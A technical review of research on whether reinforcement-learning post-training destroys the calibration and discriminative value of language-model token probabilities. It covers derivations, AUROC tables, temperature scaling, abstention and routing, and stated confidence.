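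### Why the two objectives have different optima

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that on questions of this kind A is right with frequency $q$. A model gives A the probability $p$. Its expected log-loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, so the minimum is at $p = q$, the true frequency.

Now suppose that the model samples its answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

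$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-q) + p(2q-1)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its maximum is at one end. If A is right even slightly more than half the time, the best value of $p$ is 1. With $q = 0.6$, a model that matches the true odds by answering A 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always answers A gets 0.60.

In practice, developers do not maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

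$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of response $y$ and $R(y)$ its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, then differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

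$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and the constant $\beta$ acts like a temperature. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

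Take a reference model that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and suppose these are also the true frequencies, so that the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of A against B go from 1.5 to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.05}\right) = 1.5 \times e^{4} \approx 82$$

and the probability of A rises from 60% to about 98.8%. Accuracy under sampling rises from 52% to 59.8%, while the expected log-loss rises from 0.67 to 1.77. By the standard of the reward the new model is better, even though it is now almost certain of an answer that is wrong four times in ten.

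The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the favoured answer would reach only 65%, and at 0.2 it would reach 80%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, shows that as $\beta$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward among those the reference model could produce. The penalty therefore limits the concentration rather than causing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the penalty is not the cause, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. That makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards, so rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce a 60/40 split.

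Real training may concentrate the distribution even more than the formula implies. Under the formula, two responses that earn the same reward keep their relative odds, so a model that gave one correct wording three times the probability of another would still do so after training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network often can't represent this ideal distribution exactly, so training has to end at one the network can represent. When $\beta$ is small, even a slightly higher share of valid responses outweighs any loss of similarity to the reference model. A network that produces a single valid response nearly every time has a higher share, so training moves towards it. The paper predicts this effect qualitatively but doesn't estimate how strong it is in a given model.

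This argument applies to rewards that have no term for confidence, not to reinforcement learning in general. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that rewards for correctness alone degraded calibration because they did not penalise guessing, and that adding a Brier score for the model's confidence estimate improved calibration.

### What pretraining does and does not guarantee

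The argument also requires the base model's probabilities to be a good measure of confidence. Log-loss is lowest at the true distribution, but no real model reaches that minimum, so this result does not by itself show that base models are calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* shows that calibration needs only a weaker condition. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence in all such cases would reduce its loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of data exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but unproved.

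The theorem concerns agreement with the data, which for a base model is text. Suppose seven in ten documents that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon state that it is. A model that minimises log-loss on those documents assigns this false statement a probability of 0.7, so it is calibrated to what people write but not to what is true. The two kinds of calibration coincide where the text usually contains the right answer, as in quiz questions with an answer key. There, "C" follows a certain kind of question as often as C is correct.

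This may explain why base models are well calibrated on exam questions but much less so on the census task. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* has to assume that each test resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Descriptions of survey respondents followed by a lettered income bracket are presumably rare on the internet, and Cruz and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.14 and 0.25 for their base models, mostly because the scores were too close to 0.5. A simple logistic regression trained on 1.5 million respondents had an ECE of 0.03. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that post-training destroys a calibrated measure of confidence in general, since it can only do so where pretraining has produced one. The best evidence that pretraining does produce one comes from questions in a familiar format.

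### Why rescaling may not bring the information back

The argument so far shows only that tuned models should be overconfident. The ideal solution still preserves the order of the scores. With the same $\beta$, a question that the reference model split 80/20 would end at 99.9998%, above the 98.8% of the 60/40 question. Someone with enough labelled examples could work out that a score of 99.9998% corresponds to 80% and a score of 98.8% to 60%.

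Müller and colleagues make the stronger claim that the probabilities of many tuned models can no longer be corrected to measure confidence. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which has factual questions, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. They argue that such a model "has lost any discriminative signal". Temperature scaling and similar corrections assume that answers with higher probabilities are more likely to be correct, and if they aren't, no correction can help.

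The logic of that last step is sound. A correction is a function of the old score, so two questions with the same score will also have the same corrected score. For example, no rescaling can separate right answers from wrong ones among the many MMLU questions on which GPT-4o Mini returned exactly 1.0. If the scores differ but the differences have nothing to do with correctness, the best correction is to replace every score with the model's overall accuracy.

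Müller and colleagues suggest that once the gaps between logits become very large, the differences among them are mostly noise, which could explain how training removes the order of the scores as well as inflating them. As a made-up example, suppose post-training adds about 20 to the logit of whichever answer the model favours, and that this amount varies by 3 or so from question to question for reasons unrelated to correctness. An original split of 60/40 corresponds to a logit gap of 0.4, and a split of 80/20 to a gap of 1.4. That difference of 1 is still present after post-training, but the variation of 3 largely hides it. Dividing every gap by a temperature doesn't recover the order, because it shrinks the difference and the variation by the same factor.

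The logic is much more certain than the claim that real models are in this condition. Müller and colleagues call temperature scaling ineffective for these models, but they tested only a temperature of 1. They include AUROC in their detailed results but do not use it to evaluate the models. They argue mainly from the shape of the score distributions, which cannot show whether the scores are in a useful order. In the census study, Llama 3 70B is a counterexample, with an AUROC of 0.86 both before and after tuning.

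### Thresholds and routing

If the strong claim is true of a model, it most directly affects the abstention threshold, the confidence below which a system withholds an answer and refers the question to a person. Calibrated probabilities let an operator set this threshold from costs. Suppose a check costs 1 and always finds the right answer, while accepting a wrong answer costs 5. Accepting an answer with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $5(1-p)$, which is less than the cost of a check only when $p$ is above 0.8.

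The three hypothetical models from the first section each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model 1 is calibrated, and gives 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the rest. The operator accepts the first 50, of which 5 are wrong, and checks the others, for a total cost of 75. Model 2 gives 0.99 to every answer, so the operator accepts all 100, including 30 wrong ones. This costs 150, more than the 100 it would cost to check them all. Recalibrating Model 2 turns it into Model 3, which gives 0.70 to every answer. These all fall below the threshold, so the operator checks every answer, at a cost of 100. Recalibration keeps the operator from accepting the 30 wrong answers, but it cannot reduce the cost to Model 1's 75, because it does not show which answers are safe to accept.

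Routing fails in a similar way. To save money, a system can send every question to a small model first and pass on only the low-confidence ones to a larger model. If the small model is polarized, an ordinary threshold such as 0.9 passes on almost nothing. The operator could raise the threshold until half the questions went to the larger model, but if the scores were uninformative, that half would be random. Suppose the larger model correctly answers 90% of the questions it receives. With Model 1 as the small model, the system gets 90 of 100 questions right if it keeps the 50 answers with confidence 0.9, and 80 if it keeps a random 50, at the same cost.

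These failures are easy to miss because the system keeps producing high confidence scores and a low ECE can hide the polarization. The same risk applies when one language model grades another's work and the operator uses the probability of its verdict to judge how reliable the grade is. Müller and colleagues advise checking that the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones before using them for abstention or routing. This check requires a sample of questions with known answers, preferably from the same task.

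### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Asking a second question might avoid the problem. In Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) method, a model first proposes an answer. It then gets a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. The probability it assigns to "(A)" is the confidence score. The method suits free-form answers because the score does not depend on how many ways the answer can be worded.

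P(True) worked fairly well for the base models when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers in general.

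But P(True) is itself a token probability, so anything that polarizes the letters A to D could polarize "(A)" and "(B)" too. Müller and colleagues applied the method to long-form answers from 12 tuned and reasoning models, using 57,500 responses for most of them. Many models gave scores close to 1 and few in the middle of the range, and the calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between score and accuracy. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the polarization they found in the answer letters.

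That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers left base models out of this part of the study because they did too poorly on the long-form task, so the study did not measure P(True) before tuning. P(True) can also be poorly calibrated without post-training, as it was for Kadavath and colleagues' base models when the prompt had no examples. However, those models' scores were near 50%, while the tuned models' scores were near the extremes, as one would expect if post-training had polarized them.

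## The view that the probabilities are miscalibrated but still informative

A confidence score can be far too high and still be useful if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) give the example of a model that always assigns a probability of 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones. The model is badly calibrated, since it is always right at 0.9 and never right at 0.8, but a threshold of 0.85 would catch all its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues argue that tuned models are an imperfect version of this. They think post-training distorts the level of the probabilities without erasing the information in them, so a user can still find a threshold that works by testing the model on some questions with known answers.

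### Fifteen tuned models on five tests

Plaut and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a short passage), and WinoGrande (working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to). Each model answered all 21,407 questions twice, under differently worded instructions. It replied with a letter, always using its most probable token. The researchers recorded the probability of that letter, which they call the maximum softmax probability.

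They then calculated the AUROC for each model, test and wording. The Mann–Whitney test gives the chance of a value at least that far from 0.5 if probability had nothing to do with correctness. The researchers ran it 280 times, including a second set that used the letter's logit instead of its probability. With so many runs, some results would look significant by luck, so they required a p-value below 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.05. This standard was met by 233 of the 280 results. Without the Falcon and Llama 2 families, which include the weakest models, the count was 197 of 200.

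The table shows 11 of the 15 models. Calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy over ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The first three columns are averages over the five tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | AUROC on MMLU | AUROC on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.078 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.322 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
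| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 0.225 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.224 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.125 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.092 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.298 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.255 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Yi 34B | 70% | 0.115 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 0.221 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
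| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.167 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

A model can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. The 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have nearly the same accuracy and AUROC, but Llama 3.1's calibration error is less than half of Llama 3's. Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error of all 15 models and the worst AUROC. Its accuracy on these tests is little better than guessing and its confidence is similarly low, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

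Across the 15 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.81), while calibration error had no detectable relation to accuracy (−0.07). Plaut and colleagues infer that as models improve, their probabilities will become more useful for detecting errors but no better calibrated. Fifteen models from a handful of families are weak evidence for this prediction. Accuracy also clearly doesn't fully explain the differences in AUROC, since Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are about equally accurate but have AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.76.

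Statistical significance is also easy to reach with thousands of questions. Llama 3 8B reached it on WinoGrande under both wordings with an AUROC of 0.57, which would be little help to anyone deciding which answers to check.

The chosen letter's logit was usually less informative than its probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average AUROC was 0.67 with the logit and 0.83 with the probability. Since the softmax depends only on gaps between logits, this suggests that the useful information is in how far the chosen letter's logit exceeds the others.

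The study excluded base models because many of them did not reliably answer in the required format, so it cannot show how much information tuning removed. The census study by Cruz and colleagues did compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, and found no loss of information on its task.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Plaut and colleagues tested whether the order of the confidence scores was good enough to use by letting the models decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a declined question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost either one point or two. With the two-point penalty, a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence is above 2/3. Most of these models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time, so a threshold of 2/3 would have screened out far too few answers. The researchers instead took 20 random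 questions, found the threshold that scored best on them, and applied it to the rest.

With the two-point penalty, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from −11.5 to 18.0 points per 100 questions. It withheld 58% of its answers, and the scores imply that about 81% of the remaining ones were right, compared with 63% of all its answers. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 42.5 to 52.0 by withholding 16%. A model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering, and Llama 2 7B nearly did this, withholding 98% of its answers and finishing at −1.5. Llama 3.1 8B's gain is more meaningful because never answering could not have produced a positive score.

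Improvements were much smaller under the one-point penalty, where Llama 3.1 70B gained only 1.2 points. Twenty questions are also very few for an accurate model. They contain only two or three of GPT-4o's errors on average, so the threshold depends heavily on which questions are in the sample. GPT-4o's gain under the two-point penalty was 1.5 points with 20 questions, 5.9 with ten, and 6.0 with half of all the questions.

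### Changing the level without changing the order

A threshold separates safer answers from riskier ones but does not give the chance that a particular answer is wrong. To get that, someone has to bring the level of the probabilities down. The usual method is temperature scaling, which fits the softmax temperature on questions with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little. They also show that a user doesn't need the logits, which commercial providers often withhold. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result:

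$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With only two options, this takes the $T$-th root of the odds:

$$\frac{p(T)}{1-p(T)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.999 and its answer to another 0.99. The odds are 999 to 1 and 99 to 1. Setting $T = 3$ replaces the odds with their cube roots, about 10 and 4.6, so the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.82. Both scores looked nearly certain before and now look quite different, but the first is still higher. Any two scores keep their order in this way, because a larger number has a larger cube root. AUROC therefore stays the same, and a threshold of 0.87 on the new scores selects the same answers as a threshold of about 0.997 on the old ones.

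The temperature in this example is realistic. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a best temperature of 3.3 for the tuned model Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) reports temperatures between 2.2 and 4.6 for an instruction-tuned model on a biomedical classification task. These temperatures reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.7 to 4.2, though the estimates come from only 200 examples.

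Researchers usually pick the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled questions. Mattei and Loureiro prove that exactly one temperature does this if the model got at least one of those questions wrong. If it got them all right, the best temperature is zero, which would raise the probability of every top answer to 1. Temperature scaling can therefore make overconfidence worse when the model is very accurate and the sample is small.

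With three or more options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question but can change the order of confidence between questions. Suppose the model's top answer to one question has probability 0.60 and three alternatives have 0.133 each, while its top answer to another has 0.55 and a single alternative has 0.45. At $T = 3$, the first top answer falls to 0.35 and the second only to 0.52, because flattening moves more probability to three weak alternatives than to one strong one. Such reordering can raise or lower AUROC slightly.

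### When different questions need different temperatures

Using a single temperature assumes that the model is overconfident in the same way everywhere. Suppose a model gives 0.999 to its chosen answer on every question of a two-option test. Half the questions are about geography, where it is right 91% of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 60% of the time. A temperature of 3 would calibrate the geography scores, but the law scores would need 17. The best single temperature is about 6, which lowers every score to 0.75. That matches the overall accuracy, so the ECE over the whole test is zero, but the scores are about 15 points too low for geography and 15 points too high for law.

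*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French inputs, fits one temperature on the original inputs and others on lightly and heavily edited versions. Using separate temperatures works only if the user knows which group a new question belongs to. Mattei and Loureiro also describe methods in which a neural network sets the temperature for each input. Such methods can improve discrimination as well as calibration because they use information beyond the score. In the example above, separate temperatures would give geography answers 0.91 and law answers 0.60, so a user could tell which half is safer.

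A single temperature can also correct the average confidence and still leave large errors at particular confidence levels. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1 in a task with images. The model got 53% of them right, but its mean confidence was 0.97. A temperature of 16.5 lowered the mean to 0.53, almost exactly matching the accuracy. The ECE only fell from 0.442 to 0.157, because some scores were still well above the accuracy at their level and others were well below it.

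Scaling with a single temperature improved the Brier score for those decisions from 0.439 to 0.271, but giving every decision a confidence of 0.53 would have scored better, at 0.249. The AUROC was 0.64 before scaling and 0.62 after, so the original scores contained some information about which decisions were right.

### Scores crowded near 1

Müller and colleagues object that polarization also destroys the ranking of answers by probability. The best test of this objection is a model whose probabilities are almost all close to 1. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine tuned models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability of each chosen letter. GPT-4's typical probability rounded to 100%, but its probabilities still distinguished correct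 from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.82.

For each model, the researchers found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often answers above and below that threshold were right.

| Model | AUROC | Best threshold | Right above it | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 91% | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
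| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 100% | 85% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 100% | 98% | 66% |

In four of these models the best threshold rounds to 100%, so a chart or rounded percentage would hide much of the useful variation. GPT-4 therefore resembles the altered Model 2 from the first section, whose scores were all very high but still in a useful order. The thresholds may look slightly better than they would on new questions, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose and evaluated them on the same data. That does not affect the AUROCs. The models' stated confidence was much less useful, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70.

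*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 for Microsoft-Decision-1 despite an ECE of 0.331.

These results show that scores crowded near 1 can still be informative, but neither Plaut and colleagues nor Bentegeac and colleagues tested a Qwen model, as Müller and colleagues did. The evidence for Llama is much more direct, since Llama 3.1 70B is closely related to the Llama 3.3 70B in Müller and colleagues' study. Müller and colleagues also used GPQA, which is much harder than the licensing exam, and probabilities that rank a model's answers well on questions it can mostly handle may rank them poorly on harder ones.

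Some apparent loss of information comes from rounding when probabilities are stored. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the possible values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. Software that stores the final probabilities in this format rounds everything above about 0.998 to exactly 1. Suppose the altered Model 2 gave 0.9999 to the 50 questions where it is right 90% of the time and 0.999 to the 50 where it is right half the time. Both scores would round to 1, and the AUROC would fall from 0.74 to 0.50, although the underlying logit gaps of 9.2 and 6.9 are easy to tell apart.

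A user can often avoid such ties by ranking answers by the total probability of the other options, lowest first. In this example those totals are 0.0001 and 0.001, which the format stores as different numbers because its values are much closer together near 0. In 32-bit arithmetic the problem mostly disappears, because a probability rounds to 1 only when the other options total less than about 0.00000003.

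If the provider also returns the probabilities of the other letters, this remedy may help with a model like GPT-4o Mini, which returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on nearly half of the MMLU questions. It would not help if the differences between logit gaps were mostly noise, as Müller and colleagues suspect. But noise on that scale would have pushed the AUROCs in the table close to 0.5.

### Where the order breaks down

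AUROC comes close to 0.5 in some tuned models. On questions from mainland China's medical licensing exam, Bentegeac and colleagues measured 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. On WinoGrande, where guessing gets half the answers right, Llama 3.1 8B was right 57% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.58, while the 70B version was right 78% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.76. It makes sense that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to its errors on a task it can barely do, which means users are most likely to be misled in subjects where the model is least accurate.

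Low accuracy does not explain every weak result. SOLAR 10.7B got 79% of the HellaSwag questions right, slightly more than Llama 3 70B, but its AUROC was 0.64 and Llama's was 0.82. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, larger models were generally more accurate, but their AUROC did not follow the same trend. That study derived confidence from repeated samples, so it is only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

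AUROC can also be well above 0.5 while many individual comparisons are wrong. Llama 3.1 70B has an AUROC of 0.84 on the medical exam, which means a wrong answer still outranks a right one in about one pair in six. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* also tests the ranking by comparing questions where logic alone determines which is easier. Models gave the easier question lower confidence 31% of the time.

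Most of the evidence that the probabilities rank answers usefully concerns single answer letters, and the relation between probability and correctness is less simple for answers of many tokens. *When are likely answers right?* compares several ways of generating these longer answers with ordinary low-temperature sampling. Methods that favour probable sequences without always taking the most probable one often increased both the probability of the answers and their accuracy. Beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers, and best-of-N, which picks the top-scoring answer from several samples, often increased probability but reduced accuracy.

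## The view that token probabilities do not express belief

The two views so far disagree about how much information survives post-training, but both assume that the probability a model gives an answer should match the answer's chance of being right. Wagner and Abend (2026) reject that assumption in *Express Your Doubts*. They argue that the probability of producing an answer and the probability that the answer is true are different quantities, and that a good model can have very different values for the two. On this view, a model that puts 0.99 on an answer with a 60% chance of being right is not necessarily defective, because 0.99 is only the probability that the model will write that answer.

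### Answering and believing

Their main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A language model can do three things with it. It can continue a text about a toss, in which case the probability of "heads" should match how often "heads" comes next in such texts. This need not be 60%, because writers may mention heads more often than the coin lands heads. It can also predict a toss that nobody has seen. The best policy is then to answer "heads" every time, so the probability of "heads" should be 1. Finally, it can report the chance of heads, in which case nearly all the probability should go to the text "60%". Only this last reply contains the number a user would want, and the number is in the reply's text, not in the token probabilities.

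The same distinction applies to facts. Wagner and Abend discuss two models that give the same date when asked for a person's date of birth, but one adds that it is not sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should produce that date every time. They should express their difference in confidence in their wording, and the unsure model's hedge is still needed even if it has a high probability of producing the date. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat the gap between a model's probability of producing an answer and its confidence in that answer as a failure of calibration.

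They formalise this by describing a text as the work of an agent with beliefs and goals. The probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_f P(f \mid x)\,P(f(b) = y)$$

where $b$ stands for the agent's beliefs and each $f$ is a way of turning beliefs into an answer. As a simple case, suppose there are only two such ways. One draws an answer in proportion to belief and has weight $\lambda$, and the other always gives the likeliest answer. If the agent's belief in its top answer is $q$, the probability of that answer is

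$$p = \lambda q + (1-\lambda) = 1 - \lambda(1-q)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a belief of 0.7 produces a token probability of 0.97, and a belief of 0.9 produces 0.99. These probabilities differ from the beliefs but keep their order, and someone with enough labelled questions could work out the beliefs from them. If $\lambda$ varied from question to question for reasons unrelated to correctness, a higher token probability would not always mean a higher belief. At $\lambda = 0$, every top answer would have probability 1 and the beliefs would be unrecoverable.

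Wagner and Abend's distinction is therefore compatible with either of the earlier views. It shows that the two quantities need not be equal, but how informative one is about the other has to be measured. Plaut and colleagues, and Bentegeac and colleagues, found AUROCs above 0.8 for several tuned models, which shows that one can be quite informative about the other.

### Reading belief from a forced choice

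Most of the calibration results for tuned models come from prompts that require a single letter from A to D. The task is to give the best answer, so the objection applies directly. It applies less well to base models, because exam questions in ordinary text often come with an answer key. Wagner and Abend's own framework allows for this case, since the probability of the text equals the probability of the event if the writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully.

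Wagner and Abend list Kadavath and colleagues' paper among those that generally found language models poorly calibrated, but its main result for base models was that they are well calibrated. That calibration depends on the kind of text they are trained on. If the documents contained people's guesses instead of answer keys, pretraining itself would lead a model to concentrate probability on the popular guess.

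The claim that good answering calls for concentrated probabilities holds only when the software samples the answer. Software that always takes the most probable letter gives the same reply whether that letter has a probability of 0.60 or 0.99. Image classifiers work this way, so Guo and colleagues could reasonably ask for both an accurate label and a calibrated probability from the same network. Wagner and Abend themselves describe this arrangement as a decision rule applied to a distribution. A model could therefore give its best answer every time and keep calibrated letter probabilities. The calibration disappears because training rewards sampled responses, as the reward calculation earlier showed. An operator who needed a confidence score has then lost useful information, even if the answers are as good as before.

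Wagner and Abend count the overconfidence reported in many studies as evidence for their framework, but people who attribute it to damage from post-training would also predict it. A more informative test would be whether some other output of the same model tracks correctness better than its token probabilities do.

### The first word of a solution

In a long answer, token probabilities depend on wording as well as content, and at the first token wording can matter far more than content. Kim and No (2026) wanted more varied solutions during reinforcement learning, so in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* they studied the first token of a solution, usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, made the model start with the token at a given rank, and let it write the rest as usual. The table shows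 the results for five tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Tuned model | Probability of top token | Probability of 20th token | Accuracy from top token | Accuracy from 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.739 | 0.00012 | 70.83% | 67.95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.773 | 0.000000055 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.974 | 0.0000038 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
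| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 0.00000032 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Qwen 2.5 72B assigns its top opening about 14 million times the probability of its twentieth, yet its accuracy differs by only 2.2 percentage points between the two. If the rest of the solution were equally probable in both cases, the sequence probability would also differ by a factor of 14 million. Taking the $n$-th root to correct for length would reduce the difference to about 8% for a 200-token solution, but even that would reflect the choice of opening much more than the chance of a right answer.

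The openings carry some information. For Qwen 3.6 27B, an unusual opening raises the error rate from 3.6% to 9.9%. Kim and No also tested the base version of Gemma 4 31B. Its preferences were much milder, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top token to 55.3% with the twentieth. They observe that post-training made the preference much stronger, while the evidence that the preference helped accuracy disappeared. This may be partly because the tuned model solves nearly all of these problems and can recover from an awkward start.

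The result supports Wagner and Abend on the probability of a whole response. It doesn't settle the question for forced choices, because "Let" and "To" can begin the same solution, while "A" and "B" are rival answers.

### Stated confidence

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model write out the probability that an answer is right, which they call second-order prediction. This changes the incentive, because "60%" is the accurate reply when the answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that aims only at accuracy therefore has no reason to move the number towards 100%.

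*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for RLHF models of the time, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

However, a model's ECE can halve even if its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the hypothetical Model 2 from the first section, which is right 70% of the time, always stated a confidence of 85%, its ECE would fall from 0.29 to 0.15 but its AUROC would stay at 0.50. A tendency to give round numbers below 100 could produce such an improvement. Tian and colleagues' result therefore shows that stated confidence was closer overall to accuracy, but does not show how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

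Later studies that examined stated confidence found it a poor guide to accuracy. In Bentegeac and colleagues' work on medical exams, it was generally worse than token probabilities at predicting errors. Müller and colleagues asked 12 tuned and reasoning models to state the probability that their long answers were correct. The models mostly gave the same few values, which tended to be high, and for the instruction-tuned models the calibration plots showed no relation between the stated value and accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

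Wagner and Abend accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They attribute this to weaknesses in the models' reasoning or knowledge, which better training could fix, whereas they argue that a token probability has the wrong target. Jang and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that GPT-4o described the odds given in a prompt far better than it sampled from them. But it is harder for a model to judge its own chance of being right, because the prompt doesn't contain that number. Wagner and Abend's argument is a good reason to train models to state probabilities, but not a reason for users today to trust a stated probability over a token probability that ranks answers better.

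### Grouping answers by meaning

Another way to look for belief is to sample many answers and count how many agree in meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses this method on open questions, without a list of options. The researchers give the model five worked examples and ask for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They draw 50 responses at temperature 1 and reduce each to its final answer. A simple program can do this for most mathematics responses. A second language model extracts a short answer from the rest. On factual questions, it also groups equivalent answers, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" count as one.

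The probability of a meaning $k$ is the total probability of all the strings $z$ that express it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here $B_x$ is the function that assigns each response to a group. The share of the 50 responses in the largest group estimates the highest $\pi_x(k)$ and serves as the confidence score. If 35 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.70, however they are worded. The model's answer is then "Paris", which counts as right or wrong.

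Pretraining does not refer to these groups, so it is not obvious that their probabilities should be calibrated. The paper assumes that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn, and it extends this assumption to the groups. To correct overconfidence in "Paris", a model would have to lower the probability of every "Paris" response by a suitable amount. Because it writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting at the first token, so the network already needs an internal estimate there of how likely it is to answer "Paris". The paper proves that a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction if such estimates are available throughout the response.

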